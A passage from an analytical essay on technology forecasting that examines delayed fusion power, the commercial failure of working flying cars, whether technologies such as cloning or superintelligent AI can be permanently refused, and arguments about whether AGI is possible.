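One explanation for the delay is that plasma turned out to be much harder to control than expected. This accounts well for the earliest missed forecasts. ZETA's triple product in 1957 was about a millionth of what break-even requires, so Thonemann's ten-year forecast required performance to double every six months. Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, compared fusion in 1958 with flight a hundred years before. He warned of surprises that physicists were not yet clever enough to recognise.

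The same thing happened with laser fusion. In the 1960s, the Livermore physicist John Nuckolls predicted that creating the conditions for fusion would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy, but it took two million, his successor as the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, said at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). Nuckolls had worked with a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation, in which a fuel capsule always shrinks evenly, but real capsules buckle as they shrink.

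Some of the surprises were good. In 1982 physicists found that a strongly heated plasma can suddenly switch to a state that holds its heat much better. It took until 2026 for a Swiss team to publish a reliable way to predict how much heating this takes, according to *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026). For decades physicists also didn't know whether the helium nuclei from fusion would make turbulence worse. New simulations suggest that they help, according to *The power plant players unlocking the grid* (Camp, 2026). The basic physics was sound, but physicists couldn't tell from it how a hot plasma would behave.

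Many fusion researchers prefer to blame money, and they have a document to point to. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the American energy research agency of the time, set out five levels of effort and gave a date for each:

| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|
| Maximum effective effort | around 1990 |
| Accelerated | early to mid-1990s |
| Aggressive (the reference case) | 1998 |
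| Moderately expanding | early 21st century |
| Basic research at an arbitrary level | possibly never |

The remaining work would cost roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars. Including earlier spending, the whole programme would cost about $36 billion in 1990 dollars. By 1990, eight years before the reference date, the United States had spent about $11 billion, less than a third of that total. The country never funded the programme at the level the planners had set out, so the lack of a reactor doesn't refute them. The plan also provides an independent way to measure desire, which Clarke's condition lacked.

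Even with the money, fusion power might still have been late. The reference case assumed adequate progress, and the planners acknowledged that the dates depended heavily on how optimistic one was. Later projects suggest that some optimism would have been misplaced. With the NIF laser already built and paid for, Livermore hoped to achieve ignition by 2012 but did so ten years later. ITER, backed by more than thirty countries, has fallen behind schedule partly because vessel sections did not fit together properly and cooling pipes cracked.

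Cheaper alternatives explain why governments lost interest. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) wrote that the goal of a reactor by 2000 dated from the energy crisis of the 1970s, and that energy and economic circumstances had since changed. On this account, low need delayed fusion by keeping funding low, so this explanation overlaps with the one that blames funding. Alternatives can't explain why nobody broke even by 1968, but they may well determine whether fusion ever becomes common. The 1976 planners stressed that fusion's fuel would cost almost nothing. Sunlight is also free, and the price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s. When fuel is free, the price of electricity depends mostly on how much the plant costs to build and how often it breaks down, and a fusion plant seems likely to be expensive to build and to break down often.

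The evidence therefore suggests that plasma caused the failures before about 1970, and that a mixture of money shortages, weak demand and construction trouble has caused those since. The next decade should help to distinguish between these later causes. Dina notes that AI's demand for electricity has made fusion fashionable with investors. Commonwealth Fusion Systems alone raised $863 million in 2025 and another $1 billion in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). If shortage of money was the main obstacle, well-funded companies should soon start meeting their target dates.

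### What the triple product adds

Energy forecasts have a poor record, and a technology that keeps missing its dates may be no closer than before. We can check whether fusion has come closer by following its triple product over time. The table does this with Wurzel and Hsu's figures, using 10²¹ as the value for break-even.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Share of break-even value |
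|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA (UK) | 9 × 10¹⁴ | about 1/1,000,000 |
| 1969 | T-3 (Soviet Union) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1/50,000 |
| 1976 | PLT (US) | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 1/300 |
| 1984 | Alcator C (US) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | about 1/8 |
| 1991 | JET (Europe) | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 61% |
| 1995 | TFTR (US) | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 79% |
| 2021 | JET | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 22% |
| planned | SPARC (US) | about 6 × 10²¹ | about 6 times |
| planned | ITER | 7.4 × 10²¹ | about 7 times |

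Between 1969 and 1995 the record triple product rose about 40,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 years. Fusion was therefore getting much closer in the same decades that its predicted date kept receding, contrary to the joke that it is always decades away. A forecaster who followed the triple product would have seen most of the gap to a working reactor close, while one who knew only that fusion was possible would have had no reason to be more confident in 1995 than in 1957.

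That person could still have made a bad forecast. At the same pace, a machine would have reached ITER's planned value in about 2000. Instead, no tokamak has beaten TFTR's record in more than thirty years. Much of the improvement had come from building larger machines, and the next one was too expensive for any country to build quickly on its own. The IAEA was still describing a doubling every 1.8 years in 2008, well after the records had stopped. Like Moore's law for computer chips, the trend could continue only while somebody paid for the next step. (The lower figures for JET are not a sign of decline. Its last campaigns aimed at long pulses, and in 2023 it released 69 megajoules in a single one, at a gain of 0.37.)

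Interpreting the triple product also requires knowing the temperature. TFTR set its record at 43 keV, hotter than is useful, and that plasma produced only 2.8 megawatts of fusion power for 17 megawatts of heating. For laser fusion, the measure stops being useful after ignition. Burning fuel flies apart sooner, so the triple product falls even as the energy released rises. Wurzel and Hsu therefore end NIF's curve with the August 2021 shot.

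Even a perfect measure of the plasma would cover only the physics. The original paper, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021), called the Lawson criterion "only one of many equally important factors" in whether a fusion design becomes commercially viable. Nobody can draw a similar curve for the reliability of fusion plants or the price of their electricity, because there has never been a plant to measure.

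## Why did working flying cars not spread?

Unlike fusion power stations, flying cars have existed since before the Second World War. They took off, landed and drove away on public roads, and American regulators approved two designs in the 1950s. Flying cars were therefore technically possible, but they did not become common.

### Three forecasts by Henry Ford

The best-known forecast of the flying car is Henry Ford's: "Mark my word: A combination airplane and motor car is coming." *Henry Ford Quotations* (2025), from The Henry Ford museum, traces these words to the 1 March 1940 issue of Forbes magazine. The popular version, repeated in the BBC's *Flying car technology is turning a dream into reality*, continues "You may smile, but it will come", a sentence that the museum's entry does not include.

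Ford gave no date. If he meant only that such a machine would exist, one had already flown three years earlier, in February 1937, when the American designer Waldo Waterman first flew his Arrowbile, a two-seat plane that could also drive.

Ford made bolder forecasts too. *Planes of the Future* (1928), in the Poverty Bay Herald, reported that he thought planes might be as common by 1938 as cars had been in 1918. Americans owned more than five million cars in 1918, but only about ten thousand civil aircraft in 1938. In 1941 Ford imagined a time when "almost every family will have a small plane in their back yard".

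### The machines and their buyers

| Machine | First flight | Number built | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterman Arrowbile | 1937 | 5 | Flew safely but attracted few customers |
| Fulton Airphibian | 1946 | 4 or 8 (accounts differ) | Approved in 1950, then ran out of money |
| Taylor Aerocar | 1949 | 6, one of which could not drive | Approved in 1956, but found too few buyers |
| Moller M400 Skycar | Tethered hovering only, early 2000s | Prototype | Never went on sale |

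Robert Fulton's Airphibian was the first roadable aircraft (a plane that can drive on roads) to win approval. Its owner had to take off the wings, tail and propeller and leave them at the airport (*The Automobile Gets Wings*, The Saturday Evening Post, 2022). The Smithsonian, quoted in AOPA's *Fulton Airphibian FA–3-101*, considers the Airphibian a technical success that failed in the market because of money troubles and "the inherent compromises of air and car technologies".

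Moulton Taylor met Fulton and set out to do better. The wings of his Aerocar folded back so that the car could tow them, and one person could convert it in five minutes. The manufacturer Ling-Temco-Vought agreed to mass-produce it if Taylor could find 500 buyers, but he found only about half that many.

Price may explain why working flying cars did not spread. The first Aerocars cost $12,000, about $7,000 more than the cheapest light plane. For the same money, a buyer could have bought the plane and a new family car and had about $5,000 left. The separate car would also have been faster on the road than the Aerocar, which reached only about 60 miles per hour there.

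Paul Moller, a Californian engineer, promised a four-seat Skycar that would take off vertically and fly faster than most light planes. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued his company over its claims to investors. The regulator said roughly 40 years of development had produced a prototype that could hover about 15 feet above the ground. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing. Like fusion, the Skycar still had unsolved technical problems, so its failure does little to explain why people did not buy the flying cars that worked.

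### The power needed to hover

A road holds up a car without using any energy. A hovering aircraft has to hold itself up by constantly pushing air downwards. Kasliwal, Furbush and colleagues (2019), in *Role of flying cars in sustainable mobility*, calculated the power this takes as

P = (mg/η) × √(δ/2ρ),

where mg is the aircraft's weight, η the efficiency of its motors and rotors, ρ the density of air, and δ the weight carried by each square metre of rotor area. For an electric four-seater weighing 1,188 kg with only the pilot aboard, the answer is 251 kilowatts. Cruising on its wings at 241 km/h takes just 60 kilowatts. From the same study's figures, an electric car on the highway uses about 18 kilowatts, so hovering takes roughly 14 times as much power as driving.

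Quadrupling the rotor area would halve the power needed to hover, but it would make the aircraft harder to fit on a road or in a garage. Wheels, suspension and crash protection also add weight. If they added 300 kg, hovering would take at least a quarter more power.

Taylor put the Aerocar's wings and tail on a version without the road equipment. Without that weight, it could carry four people instead of two.

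### The same trip by air and by road

Hovering is brief, however, so it matters less on a long trip. Suppose one person travels between two places 100 km apart.

- **By air:** A minute of hovering uses 4.2 kilowatt-hours and 25 minutes of cruising uses 24.8. Allowing for losses in charging, that takes about 32 kilowatt-hours from the grid.
- **By road:** Roads are rarely straight, so the electric car drives 120 km. At 0.19 kilowatt-hours per kilometre, and with the same charging losses, it needs about 25.

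At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the flight costs $6.40 in electricity and the drive about $5. The difference is too small to determine whether people fly. On a 17 km trip, about the length of an average American commute, the flight takes 9.3 kilowatt-hours and the drive 4.3, but the extra electricity still costs only a dollar.

The aircraft also saves time, though perhaps less than it seems. Kasliwal and colleagues compare a 27-minute flight with a 154-minute drive at an average of 47 km/h. At the highway speed they use, the drive takes about 77 minutes. If the traveller needs 20 minutes at each end to board and to travel to and from the aircraft, the flight saves only about ten minutes over that faster drive.

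These figures assume batteries that store 400 watt-hours per kilogram, well above the 250 assumed for the car. Fulton and Taylor had no such technology, but the calculation suggests that energy is no longer the main obstacle to personal flight.

### Training, crashes, noise and space

An American private pilot needs at least 40 hours of flight training, and most take longer. Flying is also far more dangerous than driving. In the United States, general aviation, which is civil flying outside the airlines, has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, while driving has about one per three million hours. At these rates, a million people who each flew for an hour a day would have about 3,650 fatal accidents a year, compared with about 120 if they drove. Automatic controls might greatly reduce the number of flying accidents, but Fulton and Taylor could not offer them.

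The Airphibian and the Aerocar both needed a runway, so their owners still had to drive to and from an airfield. Vertical take-off solves that problem but brings noise into places where people live. Electric motors have helped reduce that noise. In 2022 the American company Joby reported that its air taxi made about 45 decibels when it flew past at a height of 500 metres, and less than 65, the level of a normal conversation, at 100 metres during take-off and landing. Thousands of these flights a day could still bother people, though a single one might not.

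### Did regulation stop the flying car?

The engineer J. Storrs Hall argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* that neither technology nor economics prevents people from having flying cars today. He learned to fly a plane and a gyroplane to find out how hard it was, and concluded that a substantial share of people could do it. He mainly blames a change in culture, along with regulation and lawsuits. Energy use per American grew by about 2% a year until the 1970s and then stopped growing, and he attributes the halt largely to a fear of energy and progress.

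Hall is right that a good flying car would be useful. *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, from The Roots of Progress, explains that an air traveller today needs three vehicles: one to reach the airport, the plane, and another at the far end. A single fast vehicle would also make new trips practical, because doubling the distance someone can cover in an hour quadruples the area they can reach.

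But the change in energy use came too late to explain the early failures. Waterman, Fulton and Taylor all struggled to find buyers while energy use was still rising. So did the makers of ordinary light planes, whose output fell from 35,000 in 1946 to 3,632 in 1949, according to the aviation blog Jetwhine. A reader of Overcoming Bias also objected that energy use per person had levelled off before, between the world wars. If so, the plateau of the 1970s was less unusual than Hall suggests.

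Hall has better evidence about regulation, some of it quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*. Fulton's backers withdrew because of the seemingly endless expense of meeting government production standards. Taylor waited seven years for approval. In 1975 he was negotiating with Ford to mass-produce the Aerocar, and he said federal agencies had opposed it because "everybody would have one" and they couldn't handle the traffic. If that is true, regulators blocked one serious attempt, though Taylor was not a neutral witness. Regulation cannot be the whole explanation, because the Aerocar had its approval by 1956 and still attracted only about 250 orders.

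Lawsuits provide a better test, because Congress later limited them. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) describes how people could sue manufacturers over almost any plane they had ever made. National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) called the cost of this liability a major reason that production of piston-engine planes nearly ended. In 1994 Congress barred most suits over planes more than 18 years old. American deliveries of general aviation aircraft fell from 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, then rose to 2,816 in 2000 (FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*).

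The new law therefore seems to have helped, but the industry regained only about a ninth of what it had lost, and some of that recovery came from a strong economy. This is only a partial test of Hall's view, since makers were still liable for newer planes. AVweb's *Will General Aviation Survive?* attributes the collapse mostly to changes to the tax code and a large supply of used planes.

Hall also gives an economic reason. He calls helicopters "perfectly adequate first-generation flying cars", but he did not buy one because they are too expensive. He asks whether a flying car would be worth more than it cost and answers "at least a qualified yes", given the right designs. He also accepts that the whole air traffic system would need redesigning, because the United States has about 200,000 planes but nearly 300 million cars.

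Regulation and lawsuits probably made small aircraft more expensive, and they may have prevented a better flying car from following the Aerocar. But they don't explain why so few people wanted the flying cars that existed. *Where Is My Flying Car?* (Seliger, 2020), a review of Hall's book, favors a simpler explanation: flying is hard, takes a lot of energy and ends in catastrophe when it goes wrong. Electric aircraft have weakened the point about energy, but the other two fit the record better than Hall's theory does.

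### Air taxis and flying cars in late 2026

Most of the money now goes into electric air taxis, which take off vertically and cannot drive on roads. In July 2026 Joby was "on track" for commercial flights by the end of the year (Aviation Week, *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End*). By November Joby and its rival Archer had moved their first American passenger flights to 2027 (Ryan 2026, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*). Neither has a type certificate, the design approval required for routine commercial service. Joby has made demonstration flights in Texas and Florida. Archer may fly demonstrations from runways in Los Angeles, but its pilots had not yet switched from vertical flight to flight on the wings.

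The FAA, the American regulator, has finished updating its rules to let such aircraft operate, according to its *Advanced Air Mobility*. Lack of rules is therefore no longer the obstacle, though the companies still have to pass the tests.

China has gone further. In 2023 its regulator certified a pilotless two-seater made by EHang, and in 2025 it licensed two companies to carry paying passengers in the aircraft, starting with sightseeing flights.

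The Chinese carmaker Xpeng is closest to selling something called a flying car in large numbers. Its "Land Aircraft Carrier" is a six-wheeled van with a two-seat aircraft in the back. 凤凰网's *小鹏“陆地航母”订单破7000台* (2026) reports more than 7,000 orders, a price of up to 2 million yuan (a little under $300,000), and deliveries planned for mid-2027. The aircraft still lacks its certificates, and flying it will require a pilot's qualification. Xpeng has more orders than Taylor did, but many may never become sales, because customers could register interest with a deposit of 10,000 yuan, half a percent of the top price.

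### Which forecast would count as met?

Whether Ford's forecast has come true depends on what a flying car is:

| Meaning | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A machine that both drives and flies | Achieved by 1937 |
| One that a regulator has approved | Achieved in 1950 |
| One in mass production for private buyers | Planned by Xpeng for 2027, if a van carrying an aircraft counts |
| A small aircraft at almost every family's home | Not close |
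| An electric air taxi that cannot drive | Certified in China, still in testing in the United States |

The last meaning drops the car, but it is now in common use. Kasliwal and colleagues describe electric vertical take-off aircraft as "commonly known as flying cars". If Joby starts selling rides in 2027, some people will probably say that the flying car has arrived, although Ford predicted a combination of plane and motor car. Hall's definition is looser still. If helicopters count, flying cars arrived in the 1940s, which would answer the question in his title.

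The BBC article uses "viable" in two of these senses. It treats the Aerocar as proof that Ford's idea was viable, then describes the dream of a viable flying car as "frustratingly elusive". Both statements are reasonable, but the first is about whether anyone could build the machine and the second about whether people can buy and use it.

A forecaster can prevent this confusion by saying how many machines there will be, who will own them and by when. Ford came close in 1928, when he compared planes in 1938 with cars in 1918, and that forecast clearly failed. The 1940 forecast, which people still quote, has no number or date.

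## Can a possible technology be refused for good?

Few people bought flying cars, so nobody had to forbid them. But governments, scientists or the public have refused some other technologies that people wanted to pursue. Such refusals test Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which would be false if people kept inventing but never acquired some important capability within their reach. A halt to all research would neither confirm nor refute the conjecture, because it assumes that development does not effectively cease.

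Technological determinists think that refusal is hopeless. In their view, which technologies appear depends little on what people choose.

### The case that refusal fails

The oldest evidence for determinism is that several people often make the same invention or discovery independently at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any single inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963) agreed with a qualification, writing in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem.

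Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides now, and they apply this to AI. One of their examples is that Charles Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886 on opposite sides of the Atlantic. They also estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it.

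They also argue that a country that turned down advanced AI would quickly fall behind its rivals, so they expect somebody to build machines that can do every job. They accept that societies can restrict a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power. But they think that if a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", as nuclear weapons did, bans can only delay it. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

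However, the machinery and the encryption software already existed and were easy to copy. A ban on developing something new may be easier to maintain, because there is no design yet to smuggle.

### How often do inventors coincide?

A list of simultaneous inventions cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out inventions that only one person made. The 1922 list also drew heavy criticism for being vague about what counts as the same invention, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

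New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers better data. In structural biology, where researchers register each protein structure before publishing it, separate teams independently worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases. A 1966 survey of American academics implies that rivals beat them to about 2.5% of their projects. At most 0.02% of American patents had a simultaneous rival.

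If someone abandons an idea, and the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. Important ideas attract more people, and if the chance is 10% a year, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years is only 12%. New Things Under the Sun concludes that the discovery of central ideas is robust to one person abandoning them, but the discovery of more minor ideas is not.

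That supports determinism for the most important inventions. Even the lower rates are a better argument for long delays than for permanent absence, since a constant 2.5% chance each year gives a 92% chance that somebody finds the idea within a century.

But coincidences show only what happens when one inventor drops out and the others carry on. If everyone who could do the work declined, or a law stopped them, Merton's condition about attention would fail. Héroult would still have discovered the aluminium process if Hall had lost interest, but perhaps nobody would have if every chemist had avoided the subject.

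Separate societies have also made different use of the same idea. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the Mechanize essay, points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is a shortage of draught animals, though that doesn't account for the lack of wheelbarrows. The example shows that a useful invention can go unused for centuries, but it gives less support to the idea that a technology can be refused for good, because the Spanish brought carts when they arrived.

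### Valuable technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks economic pressure is weaker than determinists suppose. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists technologies that people slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including genetically modified food, nuclear power and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can also be slow when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

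AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines three cases in more depth. The most striking is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away. It might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, yet scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. Opponents say nobody has shown that it is safe, but showing this would require experiments.

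As AI Impacts admits, it is unclear who was tempted to build the technology, which weakens this evidence. A cooler planet benefits everybody, so no company could collect most of the value. Determinists can reasonably answer that a technology worth trillions to the world may be worth very little to anyone able to build it.

### Cloning, edited babies and nuclear digging

**Human reproductive cloning.** After the news of Dolly the sheep in 1997, some infertile couples and a few doctors wanted to clone people. The danger to the child was an obvious objection, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. Many governments banned reproductive cloning, but there is no binding worldwide treaty. Countries that wanted to outlaw all cloning could not agree with those that wanted to allow it for research, so after four years the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration,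 as Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005) reported.

The restraint on human cloning has held for almost 30 years. In 2002 a company linked to a religious movement claimed to have produced a cloned baby, but it never provided evidence. Meanwhile, scientists have cloned monkeys and companies sell pet cloning, so the skills needed to clone a human have kept improving.

Barnett and colleagues call cloning an apparent counterexample to their view, but reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that one generation is too short a test. They are right that the test is weak. Even with a constant 3% chance of a cloned birth each year, there would be about a 41% chance of none in 29 years.

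Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's genes and those of its descendants. It would most benefit couples who would otherwise pass on a serious disease, though most of them can already screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Laws, funding rules and professional norms did not hold editing back for long. CRISPR made it much easier in 2012, and in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins with edited genes. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

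The norm survived in a weaker form. There was no rush to copy the experiment, but research continued. By June 2026 scientists had again edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, and Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reported that some of their colleagues were alarmed. The New York startup Origin Genomics now hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

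Governments backed the use of nuclear explosives for excavation. From 1957 the American Atomic Energy Commission, encouraged by Edward Teller, planned to dig harbours and canals with nuclear bombs. A test in Nevada in 1962 moved about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater 100 metres deep, but it also spread fallout over several states. Alaskan villagers and biologists opposed a plan for a harbour near the villages, and the commission shelved it. In 1963 a treaty banned explosions that send radioactive debris across a border, which made large digging projects very difficult. A separate commission on a new canal through Central America recommended ordinary excavation in 1970, and the American programme ended in 1977.

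The Soviet Union carried on longer. It set off three charges in 1971 to begin a canal between two rivers, but never finished it. Nobody has dug this way since the 1970s. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nuclear construction as a plausible case of resisted temptation. The temptation cannot have been very great once the drawbacks were clear, though, since diggers and conventional explosives do the same job without the fallout. The refusal is not formally permanent, because the 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests, which is still not in force, lets its members reconsider peaceful explosions if they all agree.

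Of these three refusals, the one where people stopped wanting the technology looks most secure, because a ban on something people still want has to be enforced every year.

### Delay, local refusal and permanent refusal

A delay ends when people take up the technology. For decades, climate scientists treated geoengineering as a subject to avoid. Then in 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had risen more than twentyfold. A local refusal leaves others free to go ahead. Italy abandoned nuclear power after a referendum in 1987, while France kept its reactors. A permanent refusal would have to hold everywhere and forever, so nobody can point to a completed one. The restraint on cloning might be permanent, or it might be a delay that hasn't ended yet.

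A refusal has a chance of being permanent only if the yearly chance that somebody defects keeps falling, fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. This is difficult when there are many possible defectors. The table assumes that each of them independently has a 0.5% chance a year of breaking a ban.

| Possible defectors | Chance that the ban lasts 10 years | Chance that it lasts 50 years |
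|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 61% |
| 10 | 61% | 8% |
| 50 | 8% | less than 0.001% |

The number of people who could build a refused technology tends to grow, because general progress makes even a neglected technology easier to build. For the refusal to last, enforcement would have to improve faster than the technology gets cheaper, or people would have to stop wanting it. Secrecy makes enforcement harder. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

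A ban that is certain to fail eventually can still be worth having. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that someone violates it and a 5% chance that researchers find a way to make the technology safe. The safe method then comes before the violation about half the time. If better enforcement halves the chance of a violation, the safe method comes first about two thirds of the time, although the ban would still fail eventually if no one found a safe method. Grace suspects that people who discuss AI often treat a delay that cannot last for ever as no delay at all.

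This assumes that safety research continues during the ban. Some researchers think it is best done just before someone builds a dangerous system, in which case an early pause would achieve less. Delay also causes harm, as it did with the strep A vaccine. Barnett and colleagues want to hurry because they expect automated research to produce cures that could greatly extend billions of lives.

### Two attempts to stop superintelligent AI

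In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. This would be a delay with no deadline, lasting until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be developed safely and strong public support for developing it.

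Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause development of other advanced AI until the department had rules in place. Under the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and the United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

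A permanent ban in one country doesn't stop others from building the technology, so the bill's international measures matter more than its prison terms. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, though some employees of leading AI companies support it.

The wording is another difficulty. The sponsors' summary covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some models in use in 2026 could arguably meet the first test already. A ban that covers existing products has to overcome opposition from everyone who relies on them, an obstacle that bans on human cloning did not face because no business depended on human clones.

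People who think a halt cannot hold point out that an American ban would not bind developers elsewhere. They also say that if careful developers stop, less careful ones will build superintelligence first. Inspectors may struggle to catch a defector. AI Impacts notes that a nuclear power station is recognisable early in its construction, while a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. A single violation might also end a ban on superintelligence for good, whereas the norm against editing babies could recover from one experiment.

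Grace has a good reply to the argument from rivalry. If a superintelligence would probably destroy the people who built it, it gives them no advantage and they have no reason to build it. Nuclear weapons are different because a government that has them can expect to control them. Rivals who all believed in the danger of superintelligence would mainly need reassurance that the others had stopped. But they don't all believe in it, and a developer who wrongly thinks its system is safe will still see an advantage in going ahead.

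The three cases above offer little guidance on whether superintelligence could be halted, because none of those technologies promised anything like the profits or military power that people expect from AI. A halt would need stronger restraint than any of them required. It might still work for a time. Training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, so for now few actors could break a ban. As training gets cheaper, more actors will be able to break it, and the ban will become harder to maintain.

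### Does calling it inevitable help bring it about?

Merton, who thought discoveries were virtually inevitable, also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it is failing and all withdraw their money.

AI development could work the same way. Ten companies might each prefer that nobody build a certain machine, but still rather build it than let a competitor have it first. If each expects the others to hold back, and can check that they do, none has a reason to start. But if they all think the machine is inevitable, they all start, even though the physics and the economics are the same.

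Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build one first, but the German programme never came close. When this became clear in late 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed.

Trends that look like evidence of inevitability may be partly self-fulfilling too. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the writer Kevin Kelly counts the steadiness of Moore's law as a sign that the paths of technology are fixed. But for decades chipmakers planned their research to meet the expected rate of progress.

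Claims of inevitability can also benefit the people who make them. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* mentions the lecture fees and book contracts that come from seeming to know the future. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago objects that a company should not have to recruit people to bring about the inevitable. Drago compares the invitation to the pamphlet Marx wrote to start a revolution, even though he called revolution a law of history.

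The invitation fits the essay, which says that people can still choose whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it. But if a few engineers can bring it forward, a law or a shortage of engineers can presumably delay it. Barnett and colleagues therefore agree with the advocates of delay that the timing can be changed, but disagree about which way to change it. Drago wants talented people to build AI that assists workers before anyone builds AI that replaces them, but he does not argue for a halt.

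Claims that a technology is inevitable have often been wrong, so they are not always self-fulfilling. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) notes that people have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that many at the time thought inevitable. A claim of inevitability can also be part of an argument for prevention. In 2007 a report from the United Nations University called human reproductive cloning inevitable. About 50 countries had outlawed it by then and some 140 had not, so the report urged a worldwide ban, along with laws to protect the rights of the clones, according to BioEdge's *UN group calls for ban on cloned babies*. The UN never adopted a binding ban, and there is still no confirmed human clone.

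## What did possibility in principle tell forecasters about AI?

People who want to ban superintelligent AI assume that somebody could otherwise build it. The usual reason is the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts, and can prove theorems, write songs and manage a company. If it does this through physical processes, intelligence breaks no law of nature, and a machine could have it too. Many people go further and conclude that a machine will have it.

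An existing example is stronger evidence that something is possible than the lack of any known law against it. The sun was such an example for fusion, and the brain is one for AI. The brain is more encouraging in one way, because it is small and needs little power, whereas the sun confines its fuel with gravity that no engineer can copy. But neither example shows how to build the technology or how long that will take.

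### Could a computer do what a brain does?

If the brain is physical, then some arrangement of matter can be intelligent, but concluding that a computer can be intelligent requires another premise. The Church–Turing thesis, from the 1930s, holds that a simple idealised computer can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. That thesis covers only calculations. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that extending the argument to brains requires a much stronger and more controversial thesis, that such a computer could simulate any physical system to any desired accuracy. Even if that is true, a simulated brain might be far too slow on any hardware people could build.

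In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the general abilities of a person, is impossible. They accept that the brain is entirely physical and don't deny that a computer could run a complete model of it, but they say nobody can obtain such a model. It would have to include the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

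That is a good reason not to expect a particle-by-particle copy of a brain, but it is a weaker argument against other kinds of machine. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, contained no model of Kasparov's brain.

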